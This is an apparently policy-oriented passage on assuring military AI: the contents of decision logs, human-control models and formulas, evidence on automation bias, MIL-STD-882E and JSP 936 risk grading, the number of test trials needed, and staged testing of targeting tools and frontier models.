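International standards will eventually help with the log format. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that neither the international standard for AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, nor its European counterpart was final. The log contents below draw partly on what EASA wants recorded for accident investigations. Official air-safety investigations aim to prevent further accidents, not to establish individual responsibility, so a military log needs to record more about who decided what.

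- The output exactly as the system produced it, with its confidence score, a unique reference and the time from a synchronised clock.
- The input itself, not a link to it: the video frames, the sensor and its settings. For a frontier model, this means the whole prompt, including instructions hidden from the user, and the retrieved documents as they read that day.
- The exact model, or the supplier's version number and an undertaking to preserve that version. For a system that learns in the field, the last saved copy and every update since.
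- Everything around the model that could change the result, such as image processing, thresholds, filters, hardware and any random seed.
- A link to the test report and training data for that version, and any alert that conditions had left the operating envelope.
- What the operator saw, including explanations and warnings, and for how long. A screen recording is best.
- What each person did next: the name, the authority they acted under, the checks they made, and whether they accepted, changed or rejected the output. Voice traffic may be the only evidence of a warning.
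- What the system produced just before and after, including objects it did not flag, so that investigators can tell a single error from a pattern.
- What happened as a result, and any later correction.
- Gaps in the recording, and the name of anyone who opened, copied or altered the log.
- The software and instructions needed to read all this after the unit has gone home and the contractor has moved on.

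## Giving people the time and means to decide

A log can show that an officer approved a recommendation after looking at it for 20 seconds. If nobody could have found an error in that time, the approval gave no protection against one. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

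### Choosing a control model

The Australian Department of Defence leaves the choice of control model to the Accountable Officer, and names several models without defining them. In their usual meanings:

- Under direct human oversight ("human in the loop"), the system waits until a person approves each action.
- Under supervision ("human on the loop"), the system acts unless a person stops it.
- In human-machine teaming, a person and a system share a task, as when a pilot flies with an uncrewed aircraft that scouts ahead.
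- In machine-machine teaming, systems coordinate with each other, as when drones divide up a search area.

The labels "human-machine teaming" and "machine-machine teaming" don't specify who approves an attack. An uncrewed aircraft teamed with a pilot may or may not need permission to fire, so a handover record that lists only "human-machine teaming" is incomplete. Machine-machine teaming makes errors harder to spot. If one drone passes a false detection to another, the operator may see two reports that seem to confirm each other but come from a single mistake.

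Defence wants a system's purpose, capabilities and limitations to guide the choice, but gives no method for making it. One practical method is to ask how long a proper check takes, whether anyone can undo the action, and how bad a mistake could be.

| System | Time for a check | Can people undo it? | Harm from a mistake | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair scheduling | Days | Yes | A lorry off the road | Spot checks |
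| Drones dividing up a search | Seconds | Yes | Missed ground | Machine-machine teaming, with approval for anything beyond searching |
| Radio jammer | Milliseconds | Mostly | Emergency calls cut off | Fixed frequency limits, and a supervisor who can switch it off |
| Ship's missile defence | Seconds | No | A sunk ship or a destroyed airliner | Supervision, within tight limits on area and type of target |
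| Target list for planned strikes | Hours | No | Civilian deaths | Approval of each target after an independent check |

Ship defence is the hard case because waiting can also kill people. Supervision is defensible there because incoming missiles look and move unlike most other things, and because the crew can switch the system off when airliners are near. Where a mistake would be grave and permanent and there is no time to check, an approval button adds nothing, so the officer has to slow the process down, narrow what the system may attack, or not use the system.

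Supervision also needs a working way to stop the system. Suppose a munition dives for six seconds before impact. If the operator needs three seconds to notice a problem, four to decide and one to send the order, the abort command arrives two seconds late.

Habit can weaken supervision too. In 2003, two accidents involving Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to failures in automated tracking and identification, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

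### Three formulas for human control

Governments disagree about how to describe the human role in using force. The American directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". Britain's 2022 paper on AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement". Many other states want "meaningful human control". According to The Cove, 42 states, not including Australia, endorsed that phrase in a joint statement in September 2025.

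The phrases overlap. The Cove calls the American, British and NATO versions siblings and quotes British text that seeks "meaningful human control" through context-appropriate involvement. But each phrase places the burden of proof differently.

| Formula | What it would require that the others would not | What it could still allow |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Designers must show that the weapon lets commanders exercise judgement over the use of force | A weapon that nobody can contact after launch |
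| Context-appropriate human involvement | Someone must decide how much involvement each setting needs, and decide again when the setting changes | Limits set in advance instead of live supervision |
| Meaningful human control | The person must understand the likely effects and have a real chance to change them, whatever the setting | Automation within limits tight enough for a person to foresee the results |

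The last row is an interpretation, because supporters of meaningful human control have not agreed on a definition. Some would accept strict limits on area and time as control, while others want a person to be able to intervene throughout.

Suppose a munition searches for radars across 40 kilometres for two hours with no radio link. It could meet the American formula if the commander knows the area and tests show that the munition stays within its limits. Officials applying the British formula might accept it over open sea but reject it near a town. It would probably fail a requirement for meaningful human control near the town, and perhaps at sea as well, because nobody could respond if a fishing fleet arrived in the second hour.

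States are not close to settling the wording. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the parties to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons failed to agree to negotiate a treaty. Decisions under the convention need consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed. An expert group will draft an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it should bind them. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how "negotiate" became "elaborate" during the final night and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions disappeared.

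An Accountable Officer can't wait until 2028 for a definition, but can record how long the operator will have to decide, what evidence they will see apart from the AI's output, and how they can stop the system. That record would help to show compliance with any of the three formulas.

### How often people follow wrong advice

Automation bias can defeat any of these arrangements. Horowitz and Kahn tested for it in 9,000 adults across nine countries, including Australia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by its wings and tail. They then received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was correct or incorrect at random.

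People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice. Their estimated chance of switching was 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least background in AI and 16% for those with the most. These figures include switches to right answers, so they measure how much people relied on the AI, not how often it misled them.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets did the same task in May 2025. In the easier rounds, they switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public.

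Those percentages seem to count every round with AI advice, including rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Cadets may have missed more than 8.3% of the errors, because a cadet who had already misidentified the aircraft had no reason to switch when the advice agreed.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably overstates their distrust, because it appears to include trials in which people kept an answer that was already right. Rejecting good information can still be deadly, as when the crew of the *Vincennes* misread a climbing airliner as an attacker.

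People did much worse when they were unsure of what they had seen. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reported a simulated drone mission with 135 participants. Each saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to recall how one had been marked. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, close to guessing. The task did not imitate real targeting procedures, and participants never learned whether they or the robot had been right.

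Medical experiments, unlike these two, test professionals doing work they know. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

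Other experts have been better at resisting AI errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI advice. Wrong advice overturned a correct first judgement in about 7% of cases, although the AI improved performance overall. In the trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, 6.5% of responses from a cardiology model called AMIE contained clinically significant fabrications, and the cardiologists overseeing it caught most of them.

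Motivation may explain some of the spread. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that much of the evidence for automation bias came from paid online workers with no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing their normal work found weaker bias or none. This is encouraging for trained targeting staff, but the mammogram readers were also experts on a familiar task, and many of them failed. None of these studies measured automation bias in a real strike cell, so a commander cannot apply their figures to one.

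### What a human check is worth

Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets and 6% of them, or 60, are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors would miss 12, while one who catches 20%, about the rate of the inexperienced radiologists, would miss 48. Both reviewers' units could truthfully report that a person approved every target.

| Share of errors caught | Errors approved | Share of approved recommendations that are wrong |
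|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12 | 1.3% |
| 45% | 33 | 3.4% |
| 20% | 48 | 4.9% |

The table assumes that the reviewer approves every correct recommendation. Some reviewers catch more errors only because they reject more recommendations overall, including correct ones, so a unit should measure both the errors caught and the correct recommendations rejected.

A human check can be relied on only to the extent that reviewers have been shown to catch errors. A unit can measure their catch rate by planting known errors among realistic recommendations in an exercise, without telling reviewers which they are. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, the estimate is 80%, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be between about 67% and 89%. At those rates, reviewers would miss between 7 and 20 of 60 errors.

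The planted errors should also be about as rare as real ones. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If half the recommendations in an exercise were wrong, reviewers would stay alert, and the exercise would overstate how well they catch errors in real use.

Staffing also limits how many errors reviewers catch. Checking 1,000 recommendations in a day at 90 seconds each takes 25 hours, which requires four people on eight-hour shifts. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the unit needs 21 people. With only four reviewers, it can properly check fewer than 200 recommendations a day, and should limit the software's output to that number instead of shortening the checks.

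### Which remedies have evidence behind them

In the 2023 Political Declaration, states promised training that reduces the risk of automation bias. The West Point results are consistent with training helping, but the study did not assign participants to it at random, and the cadets were also better at the task in practice rounds. They switched answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as having had "extensive testing and training". The description, however sensible it sounds to rely on it, had no connection in the experiment with whether the advice was right.

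Job experience may matter more than lessons about AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found, in a simulation with 20 radiology residents, that those at the higher training level had about 91% lower odds of automation bias. The sample was small, so the result needs to be replicated.

Warnings about particular cases have better support. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested them in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). They gave 72 physicians six cases with ChatGPT recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy score and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings by three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). All 72 physicians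 had previously received AI training, so training alone had left room for improvement.

The evidence for a forced delay is thinner. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found less overreliance with interfaces that made users think before accepting advice. One of the three interfaces imposed a wait, but the main result combined all three. Rosbach and colleagues found that time pressure made automation-bias errors larger but not more frequent. Extra seconds probably help only if the reviewer has something to check.

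Independent verification can mean that a reviewer forms a view before seeing the AI's answer, as in a trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in which 70 clinicians worked with a system that compared their diagnosis with its own. Answering first makes it possible to see when the AI changed someone's mind, but it doesn't prevent the change. Participants in the aircraft and drone experiments also answered first, and in the drone experiment most of them changed their answers when the robot disagreed.

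The stronger form is separate evidence, such as a second sensor or a recent report from someone on the ground. Holbrook and colleagues' participants could consult only their memory. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer AI errors when a correction took extra work. An interface that requires a form to reject a target but only one click to approve it encourages approval.

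None of these experiments tested a second human reviewer. If two reviewers each independently caught 20% of 60 errors, about 38 would remain, compared with 48 after one reviewer. If each caught 80%, two or three would remain. But if both look at the same blurred image and the same confidence score, they will tend to miss the same errors, and the second may check less carefully because the first has already approved.

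### Procedures for a strike cell

The Cove's contributor who described the commander with 90 seconds to decide proposes five procedures for units to try until doctrine is updated. One is keeping the record of each AI-assisted strike, which could also help a unit estimate its catch rate. The other four take place before the strike.

Spoken confirmation has the weakest support. The operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's identifier and any flag on the data, and the commander acknowledges each one aloud. This would stop a commander from overlooking a flag. But three of the four items come from the machine or describe it, and hearing a score of "point nine four" may only make the commander trust it more. The operator should also have to say what evidence other than the AI's output supports the target.

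The "bias flag" marks recommendations that come from a partner, from a recently updated model, or from a model whose training data is of unknown origin. The strike can still go ahead, but the paperwork and later review change. The trial by Qazi and colleagues gives indirect support for flags that people see before they decide, but its traffic lights differed from case to case. In a coalition where a partner supplies most of the targeting tools, nearly every recommendation would carry the bias flag, and staff would soon ignore it. A flag specific to the case, such as "looks like a drilling lorry", would be more useful.

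A second authority would have to approve strikes above a set threshold, such as a level of expected civilian harm. This is sensible for the gravest decisions if the second person has different evidence, or at least hasn't heard the first person's conclusion. The Cove proposes that each unit set a maximum delay, which also needs to be long enough for the second person to review the strike.

The five questions in the legal officer's script cover whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI, whether the strike is proportionate, where the data came from, whether Australian rules of engagement allow it, and what the officer would ask with ten more seconds. The first question has the best support of anything in the proposals because it requires separate evidence. The last could bring out a doubt that nobody has voiced.

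In The Cove's scenario, however, the legal officer has only 30 seconds to advise, or six seconds per question. Staff would have to gather most of the answers before the recommendation reaches the commander. The proposals also leave open what happens if time runs out before someone has answered. Except where the unit must fire to defend itself or others, the default should be not to strike, so that a strike doesn't go ahead merely because time ran out.

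## Deciding how much testing a system needs

Measuring how many errors a strike cell's reviewers catch takes staff, time and realistic material. Australia's policy does not require that effort for software that handles leave requests, because controls need only be proportionate to the consequences. But the Australian Department of Defence provides no scale for grading consequences or matching levels of testing. Each Accountable Officer therefore has to decide what "proportionate" means for a system, and defend that decision if something goes wrong.

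The officer can borrow from two allies. An American safety standard grades software and sets its level of rigour, meaning the amount and depth of testing and analysis it needs. A British directive settles who must approve the risk. Together they suggest this procedure:

1. List the ways the system could cause harm, including by working exactly as designed.
2. Rate the severity of the worst credible result of each.
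3. Rate how much control the software has, and whether a person or a separate safeguard could step in in time.
4. Read off the level of rigour.
5. Do the work, record the risk that remains, and have the right official accept it.

### The American matrix

The standard is the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. It has four categories of severity:

- Catastrophic: a death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million.
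- Critical: permanent partial disability, injuries that may put three or more people in hospital, reversible but significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $1 million.
- Marginal: an injury that costs a day's work or more, moderate environmental damage, or a loss of at least $100,000.
- Negligible: anything less.

For hardware, engineers combine severity with probability. They can estimate how often a fuel pump will fail because thousands of similar pumps have failed before. The Department of Defense considers such an estimate "difficult at best" for a single software function, which usually has no comparable history. For software, it therefore combines severity with the software's degree of control, which gives a "software criticality index" from 1 to 5.

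| Control the software has | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: nobody can detect the problem and step in | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous: an independent safeguard has time to act, or an operator must act at once on what the software displays | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault tolerant: several independent safeguards cover each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
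| Influential: informs an operator, who need not act to prevent harm | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index then sets the minimum work.

| Index | Minimum work | Risk to record if the work is incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth | High |
| 2 | Analyse requirements, architecture and design; test safety in depth | Serious |
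| 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth | Medium |
| 4 | Test safety | Low |
| 5 | None | None |

Software with an index of 1 can still be acceptable, but it is expensive to check. Each function gets its own index, so a tool's map display may need less checking than the part that picks targets. If the checks are unfinished, the programme manager must either pay to complete them or seek formal acceptance of the recorded risk. Separate acquisition rules determine which official can accept it. A representative of the users must also agree to any high or serious risk, but nobody has to agree on behalf of civilians who live near the target.

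The standard also ranks remedies. Engineers should first try to design the hazard out, then reduce it by changing the design, then add a safeguard, then a warning. Procedures and training come last, and programmes should avoid relying on them alone where the harm could be catastrophic or critical. Having an operator check a targeting tool's output is a procedure, so it is the weakest kind of remedy.

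Two parts of the standard need adjusting for AI under the Australian policy. The standard covers "mishaps", which are mostly unintentional harms, so an Australian team also has to consider the harms a system causes when it works as designed. The work for index 1 and index 2 differs only in analysis of the code, which reveals little about a neural network. The UK Ministry of Defence instead requires teams to show that the training method and the data together meet the requirement. A team using the American matrix should examine the training data at least as closely as the code.

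The standard is changing slowly. A revision in September 2023 added a definition of civilian harm and an instruction for programmes to identify requirements for reducing it (Hales, 2023, *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*). The plan behind the revision called for weapons features such as aborting after launch and adjustable explosive yield. Hales lists no change to the severity categories. A working group later found 62 gaps in the standard, and DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, describe plans for a successor, 882F, if the Pentagon decides to revise the standard. The catalogue entry for GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists the 2023 revision as current.

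### The British approval levels

JSP 936, the British directive on dependable AI, rates each use of AI by impact and likelihood together. The rating determines who approves it.

| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | Second permanent under-secretary, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | A body that oversees all of defence, such as the Investments Approvals Committee |
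| Moderate or minor | The organisation concerned, such as the Army, which may delegate |

The UK Ministry of Defence gives special attention to AI used for "kinetic effects" (physical force) and to novel or contentious applications. Teams must refer these uses to the ministry's AI policy unit if the risk is high enough that someone at the top of the department must be responsible for it.

The published directive does not define the five ratings. The criteria are in Part 2, a risk assessment toolkit that is not open to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for a discussion tool developed with Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. The ministry's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024) describe an early version of the toolkit, which began with a quick triage and matched each risk to an approval level.

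Besides approval, the directive sets duties that apply throughout a system's life. In the list below, as in the directive, "must" marks a compulsory duty and "should" a recommended one.

- Teams must assess ethical risk at the start, and again after any change that could alter it. For components with a major or higher risk, they should record why AI is a better choice than existing technology.
- They must define the operating envelope and performance targets, and analyse the hazards that AI introduces, including faults in the data.
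- They must keep training, test and verification data separate. A separate team uses the verification data to check the model.
- They must demonstrate performance across the envelope, including at its edges, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. They must also show that the system behaves safely outside it.
- Once the system is in use, they must monitor both its performance and its surroundings. If it supports an important or risky decision, an expert should make additional checks on its output.
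- Large or ethically significant projects should have an ethics manager and independent ethics assurance.
- Nobody may adopt AI where the uncertainty in the assurance itself is too great.

The directive also requires the owners of "medium or high risk" projects to inform their Responsible AI Senior Officer, although the five-point scale has no "medium" or "high" rating. The cautious reading is that owners must report any project rated moderate or above.

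The directive specifies who signs off, but because it deliberately has no scale of dependability, risk owners judge for themselves how much evidence they need. A team that cannot meet a requirement must assess and manage the extra risk. The cover note calls the directive an "aiming point". A year later, the UK Ministry of Defence said its work on responsible AI was still at a "formative stage".

### How many trials are enough

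Neither document sets a number of trials, but statistics can supply one. Suppose a system has a probability p of failing in each trial. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To claim with confidence C that the true failure rate is below p, testers need that chance to be no more than 1 − C, because otherwise a clean result could too easily be luck. Solving for n gives:

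n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials at 90% confidence | At 95% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Ruling out a 1% failure rate at 95% confidence takes 299 trials if none fail, or 473 if the test plan allows one failure. A system has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. With a failure rate of 0.5%, half the 1% target, it has only about a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure.

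Raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra trials, but demonstrating a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many. In the American standard, a mishap is "improbable" only if its probability is below one in a million. Testers would need about three million trials without a mishap to show that at 95% confidence, which is not feasible for a missile. For the most serious hazards, testing has to be combined with analysis and independent safeguards.

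The formula holds only if the trials are like random draws from real use. Suppose a classifier fails once in 10,000 images by day and once in ten at night. It would probably pass 2,995 daytime trials, so the formula would suggest a failure rate below 0.1%. But if 30% of its real use is at night, its actual failure rate is about 3%.

The trials must also be independent. A thousand frames from one video of one lorry are closer to one trial than to a thousand. An enemy looks for the situation that makes the system fail and repeats it, rather than presenting situations at random, so a failure rate applies only to a stated operating envelope and the countermeasures that testers tried. If a system must work in desert, forest, town and snow, showing a failure rate below 1% in each environment takes 299 trials per environment, or 1,196 in all.

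### Three systems graded

The British approval levels in this table are estimates, since the full criteria are not public.

| System | Worst credible failure | Severity | Control | Index | Likely British approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-request chatbot; a clerk confirms refusals | A soldier wrongly loses leave | Negligible or marginal | Influential | 4 | The organisation |
| Jammer that learns in the field, with one fixed frequency filter | An emergency call fails and a patient dies | Catastrophic | Semi-autonomous | 1 | Defence-wide body or higher |
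| Target-recommendation tool with one hurried reviewer | A strike on the wrong house kills a family | Catastrophic | Semi-autonomous at best | 1 | Second permanent under-secretary or ministers |

The American severity scale gives little weight to the chatbot's likely harms, because an unfair refusal rarely injures anyone or costs much. The British directive also counts psychological harm and discrimination, and explicitly covers language models used in human resources. A team could test the chatbot on 299 varied requests from past files. A clerk could check the answers in about 25 hours, at five minutes each. If the chatbot issued refusals without a clerk, it would count as autonomous. If a refusal could also plausibly make someone ill enough to miss work, the index would rise to 3.

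Ordinary office tools fall outside the British directive, JSP 936, when their output carries little risk. Some bodies apply it anyway. The SSRO, which regulates the pricing of defence contracts awarded without competition, has published a statement on its use of Microsoft 365 Copilot that commits it to monitoring in line with the directive.

The jammer is harder to test because the formula assumes a fixed failure rate, and a model that changes by the hour does not have one. A fixed filter keeps the jammer off protected frequencies, and its test results stay valid because it does not learn. An automated rig that tries one varied transmission a second could run 2,995 trials in 50 minutes and 29,956 in a little over eight hours. The filter does not change the index, since semi-autonomous software with a catastrophic hazard still scores 1. Adding several independent safeguards would change the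 score to 2, which is less critical. The learning part still needs separate tests, because a jammer that learns the wrong response may fail to stop a drone.

Calling the target tool "decision support" can greatly reduce the testing it needs. A supplier might classify the tool as influential because it only informs an officer, and so claim an index of 3, which would remove the analysis of design and code. But the Department of Defense defines influential software as producing "safety-related" information, a term it reserves for marginal and negligible harm. A tool whose errors can kill does not fit that definition, although the matrix confusingly includes a cell for influential software with catastrophic results.

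The redundant category covers information used for critical decisions only if each hazard has several independent safeguards. A second sensor and a reviewer who judges the target before seeing the recommendation might qualify. A single officer who has 20 seconds to decide and sees the same blurred image as the tool does not. If there isn't enough time for anyone to intervene, the tool should count as autonomous, even if someone is formally assigned to review its output.

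Testing it also takes a lot of work. To show that fewer than 1% of approved targets are wrong, a team would need to run 299 realistic cases with known answers and find no mistakes. If an analyst needs three hours to prepare each case, that is about 900 hours of work. The strike cell whose reviewers caught 80% of errors, leaving 1.3% of approved targets wrong, would have almost no chance of passing.

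### How a dangerous system gets a low grade

The people who rate severity often have a deadline, and a lower rating saves them months of work. They may record the immediate result ("analyst sees wrong label") instead of the eventual one ("strike kills civilians"). For autonomous software, moving a hazard from catastrophic to marginal changes the index from 1 to 3. Someone outside the project should check the ratings by tracing each failure to the people it could affect. For anything used in targeting, a rating below catastrophic should come with a written reason.

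Even a rating made in good faith can obscure the scale of the harm, because one death, 500 deaths and the loss of a $10 million drone are all rated catastrophic. An officer comparing two systems with an index of 1 also needs to know how many people each could kill before anyone noticed the fault.

The British method has a different weakness. Teams base the approval level on residual risk, the risk left if the controls are in place and working as intended. If a team assumes that reviewers catch nearly every error, it may rate a severe risk as moderate, and the project may never go to anyone outside its own organisation for approval. Teams should measure what share of errors reviewers catch and base the rating on that.

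Harm that is rare or slight in each use can add up over thousands of uses. Suppose a tool's errors lead to a wrongful strike once in every 10,000 recommendations. Under the American guidance, that probability is "remote" when counted per recommendation, so a catastrophic hazard would be a serious risk. If the force receives 20,000 recommendations a year, it should expect two wrongful strikes a year, with about an 86% chance of at least one. Counted per year, the same hazard is "frequent" and the risk rises to high. The guidance allows programmes to count by missile firings, flight hours, years of service or other measures, so their choice can change the grade. A sensible rule is to count all expected use across the force for a year.

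The chatbot needs the same treatment. If it wrongly refuses 1% of 40,000 leave requests, 400 people lose leave. If most of them are single parents, the force has a discrimination problem that no one could see from a single refusal. Testers should therefore report errors by group as well as overall.

### When delay also costs lives

Soldiers may die while they wait for a system that would have protected them. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that poor assurance can cause harm either by putting unsafe systems into use or by holding systems back until the opportunity has passed. Yet a risk scale that grades only the new system leaves out the risks of continuing without it.

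Under the British directive, a team whose AI replaces older technology or human judgement may argue that the risk is no greater than before. This comparison is fair if someone has measured how well the old method performed, and if the amount of use stays the same. Suppose human planners get 2% of 50 targets a month wrong, and new software gets 1% of 500 wrong. The software has half the error rate, but its users would attack five wrong targets a month instead of one.

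An officer can also directly estimate how many deaths a delay would cause. In an invented example, 100 drones attack a force each month, and every ten that get through kill one soldier on average. The old jammer stops 40 drones and the new one stops 70, so three more soldiers die each month without the new jammer. But there is a 30% chance that the new jammer has a fault that would kill four civilians a month for five months before anyone traced it. Fielding it untested would therefore cause an expected six civilian deaths. Two months of testing would find the fault if there is one, and the first two weeks would have a two-thirds chance of finding it.

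| Period of testing | Expected deaths from waiting | Expected deaths avoided by finding the fault |
|---|---|---|
| First two weeks | 1.5 | 4 |
| Next six weeks | 4.5 | 2 |

On these figures, the force should test for two weeks, field the jammer if it passes, and finish the tests while troops use it. Testing for the full two months would lose as many lives as it saved, so it would be no better than not testing.

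Real estimates will be much less certain, and they often come from people who want the system. The calculation also treats lives as interchangeable, although the soldiers who benefit are not the civilians who bear the risk, and those civilians have no say. IHL also prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, however many soldiers they might save.

Urgency should therefore affect who accepts the risk and for how long, but not the grade. Under the American standard, if a programme fields index 1 software before finishing the required work, the index stays at 1, and an official has to accept a high risk with the users' agreement. For the jammer, the official could limit that acceptance to one sector of the front and to the six weeks before the remaining tests are due.

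## Testing before use and after every change

A system can pass 299 trials on stored photographs and still fail when an enemy jams its video link or a tired operator misreads its screen. Testing therefore proceeds in stages, each adding more of the real system and its surroundings. Faults are cheapest to fix when they are found early, but some appear only in later stages.

### From the data to the battlefield

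Testing of the software that marks rocket launchers in drone video should start with the data, before anyone runs the model. Testers count the images for each kind of vehicle, season, time of day and camera. For version 4.2, which mistook drilling lorries for launchers, this count would show whether the training set contained any drilling lorries, but it would not reveal a kind of vehicle that nobody had thought to list. Two analysts separately label the same sample, and how often they disagree roughly indicates how reliable the labels are. Testers also look for images that appear in both the training set and the test set, because a model can score well on pictures it has memorised.

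Next, testers run the model on labelled images that were not in its training data. They count missed launchers and false marks separately, for each kind of vehicle and each set of conditions. They also check whether the confidence scores are accurate. About 90 of every 100 vehicles marked at 0.90 should be launchers. These tests are the best way to compare versions because they are easy to repeat. But they cover only the model, so they would not detect a fault in another program that puts a correctly marked launcher 200 metres from its true position.

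Engineers find errors of that kind by installing the model on the real drone and ground station. They measure the delay between camera and screen and the error in each position, then cut the radio link to see what happens. The system should warn the operator that the picture has frozen, because displaying old marks as if they were current is dangerous. The Pentagon's independent test office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), often finds faults at this level. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists immature software, poor reliability and poor network connections among the common problems.

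Operator tests use the people who will run the system, under their normal workload. Testers measure how many planted errors the operators catch, how many correct marks they reject and how long each check takes. According to DOT&E, surveys are often the only way to evaluate workload, fatigue and frustration. But an operator can find a tool pleasant to use and still approve its mistakes, so surveys cannot replace tests with planted errors. Operators also know that nobody will die in an exercise, so they may behave differently in war.

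In an operational trial, a unit carries out a whole mission while an opposing team tries to defeat the system with decoys, camouflage or jamming. DOT&E judges, among other things, whether the unit can complete its mission with the system ("effectiveness") and whether the system is reliable, safe and usable enough for troops ("suitability"). Its results for fiscal 2025 cover conventional weapons and software as well as AI, and the samples are small:

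| DOT&E's finding | Fiscal 2025 | Previous nine years |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 4 of 11 systems | 53% |
| Suitable | 3 of 13 systems | 48% |

Testing was fully adequate in only 16 of 26 evaluations. In some of the others, troops received the system before any operational test, or testers tried a different version from the one troops received. Even a good trial doesn't test the system against tricks that the opposing team did not think of. Simulation can add situations too dangerous or expensive to stage, provided testers have compared its predictions with live results.

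Once the software is in service, staff check a random sample of its output against other evidence. Suppose 2% of its marks were wrong in trials. If that rate held, a unit that checks 100 marks a week would find six or more wrong ones in fewer than 2% of weeks, so six is a sensible alarm level. If the rate trebled to 6%, the unit would reach that level in just over half of all weeks. The sample should also include vehicles that the software did not mark, or staff will never find the launchers it missed. Monitoring works poorly where nobody learns whether the software was right, for example after a strike on a building that no one can later visit.

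After an accident or near miss, investigators replay the logged inputs, search older logs for the same error and add the case to the permanent tests. This gives them evidence from real conditions, but only about failures that somebody noticed and reported. Sometimes the fault is outside the model. A Pentagon advisory panel that reviewed the Patriot missile accidents of 2003 found that operators could not challenge the sensor data once conditions no longer matched the system's assumptions (cited in Kane and Chaudhry, 2026, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*). Retraining a model would not fix that kind of fault, so the team would have to redesign the display and repeat the tests with operators.

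### Why frontier models strain the sequence

A launcher detector has one task, and every test image has a right answer, whereas staff can ask a frontier model to summarise reports, plan a patrol or write code. No set of test cases covers everything they might ask, so testers can approve the model one task at a time. An approval for summaries does not extend to patrol plans. If the task is to summarise ten intelligence reports, testers can compare each statement in the summary with the reports and count invented claims and serious omissions. Experts will sometimes disagree about which omissions are serious, so a second person should also grade some of the summaries.

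Answers to the same prompt also vary from run to run. If a prompt produces a dangerous mistake one time in ten, testing it 20 times instead of once raises the chance of catching the mistake from 10% to 88%.

Published scores cannot replace these tests because error rates vary widely by task. In August 2026 Kane and Chaudhry cited results from HalluLens, a benchmark for false answers, in which frontier models got roughly 27% to 85% of short factual questions wrong. When asked about things that don't exist, models invented answers up to 94% of the time. The benchmark dates from 2025, so those rates may not describe the newest models. Serious fabrications were much rarer in the trial of the cardiology model AMIE. A headquarters could not use any of these figures to predict how often a model will invent a fact in the intelligence summaries the headquarters produces with it.

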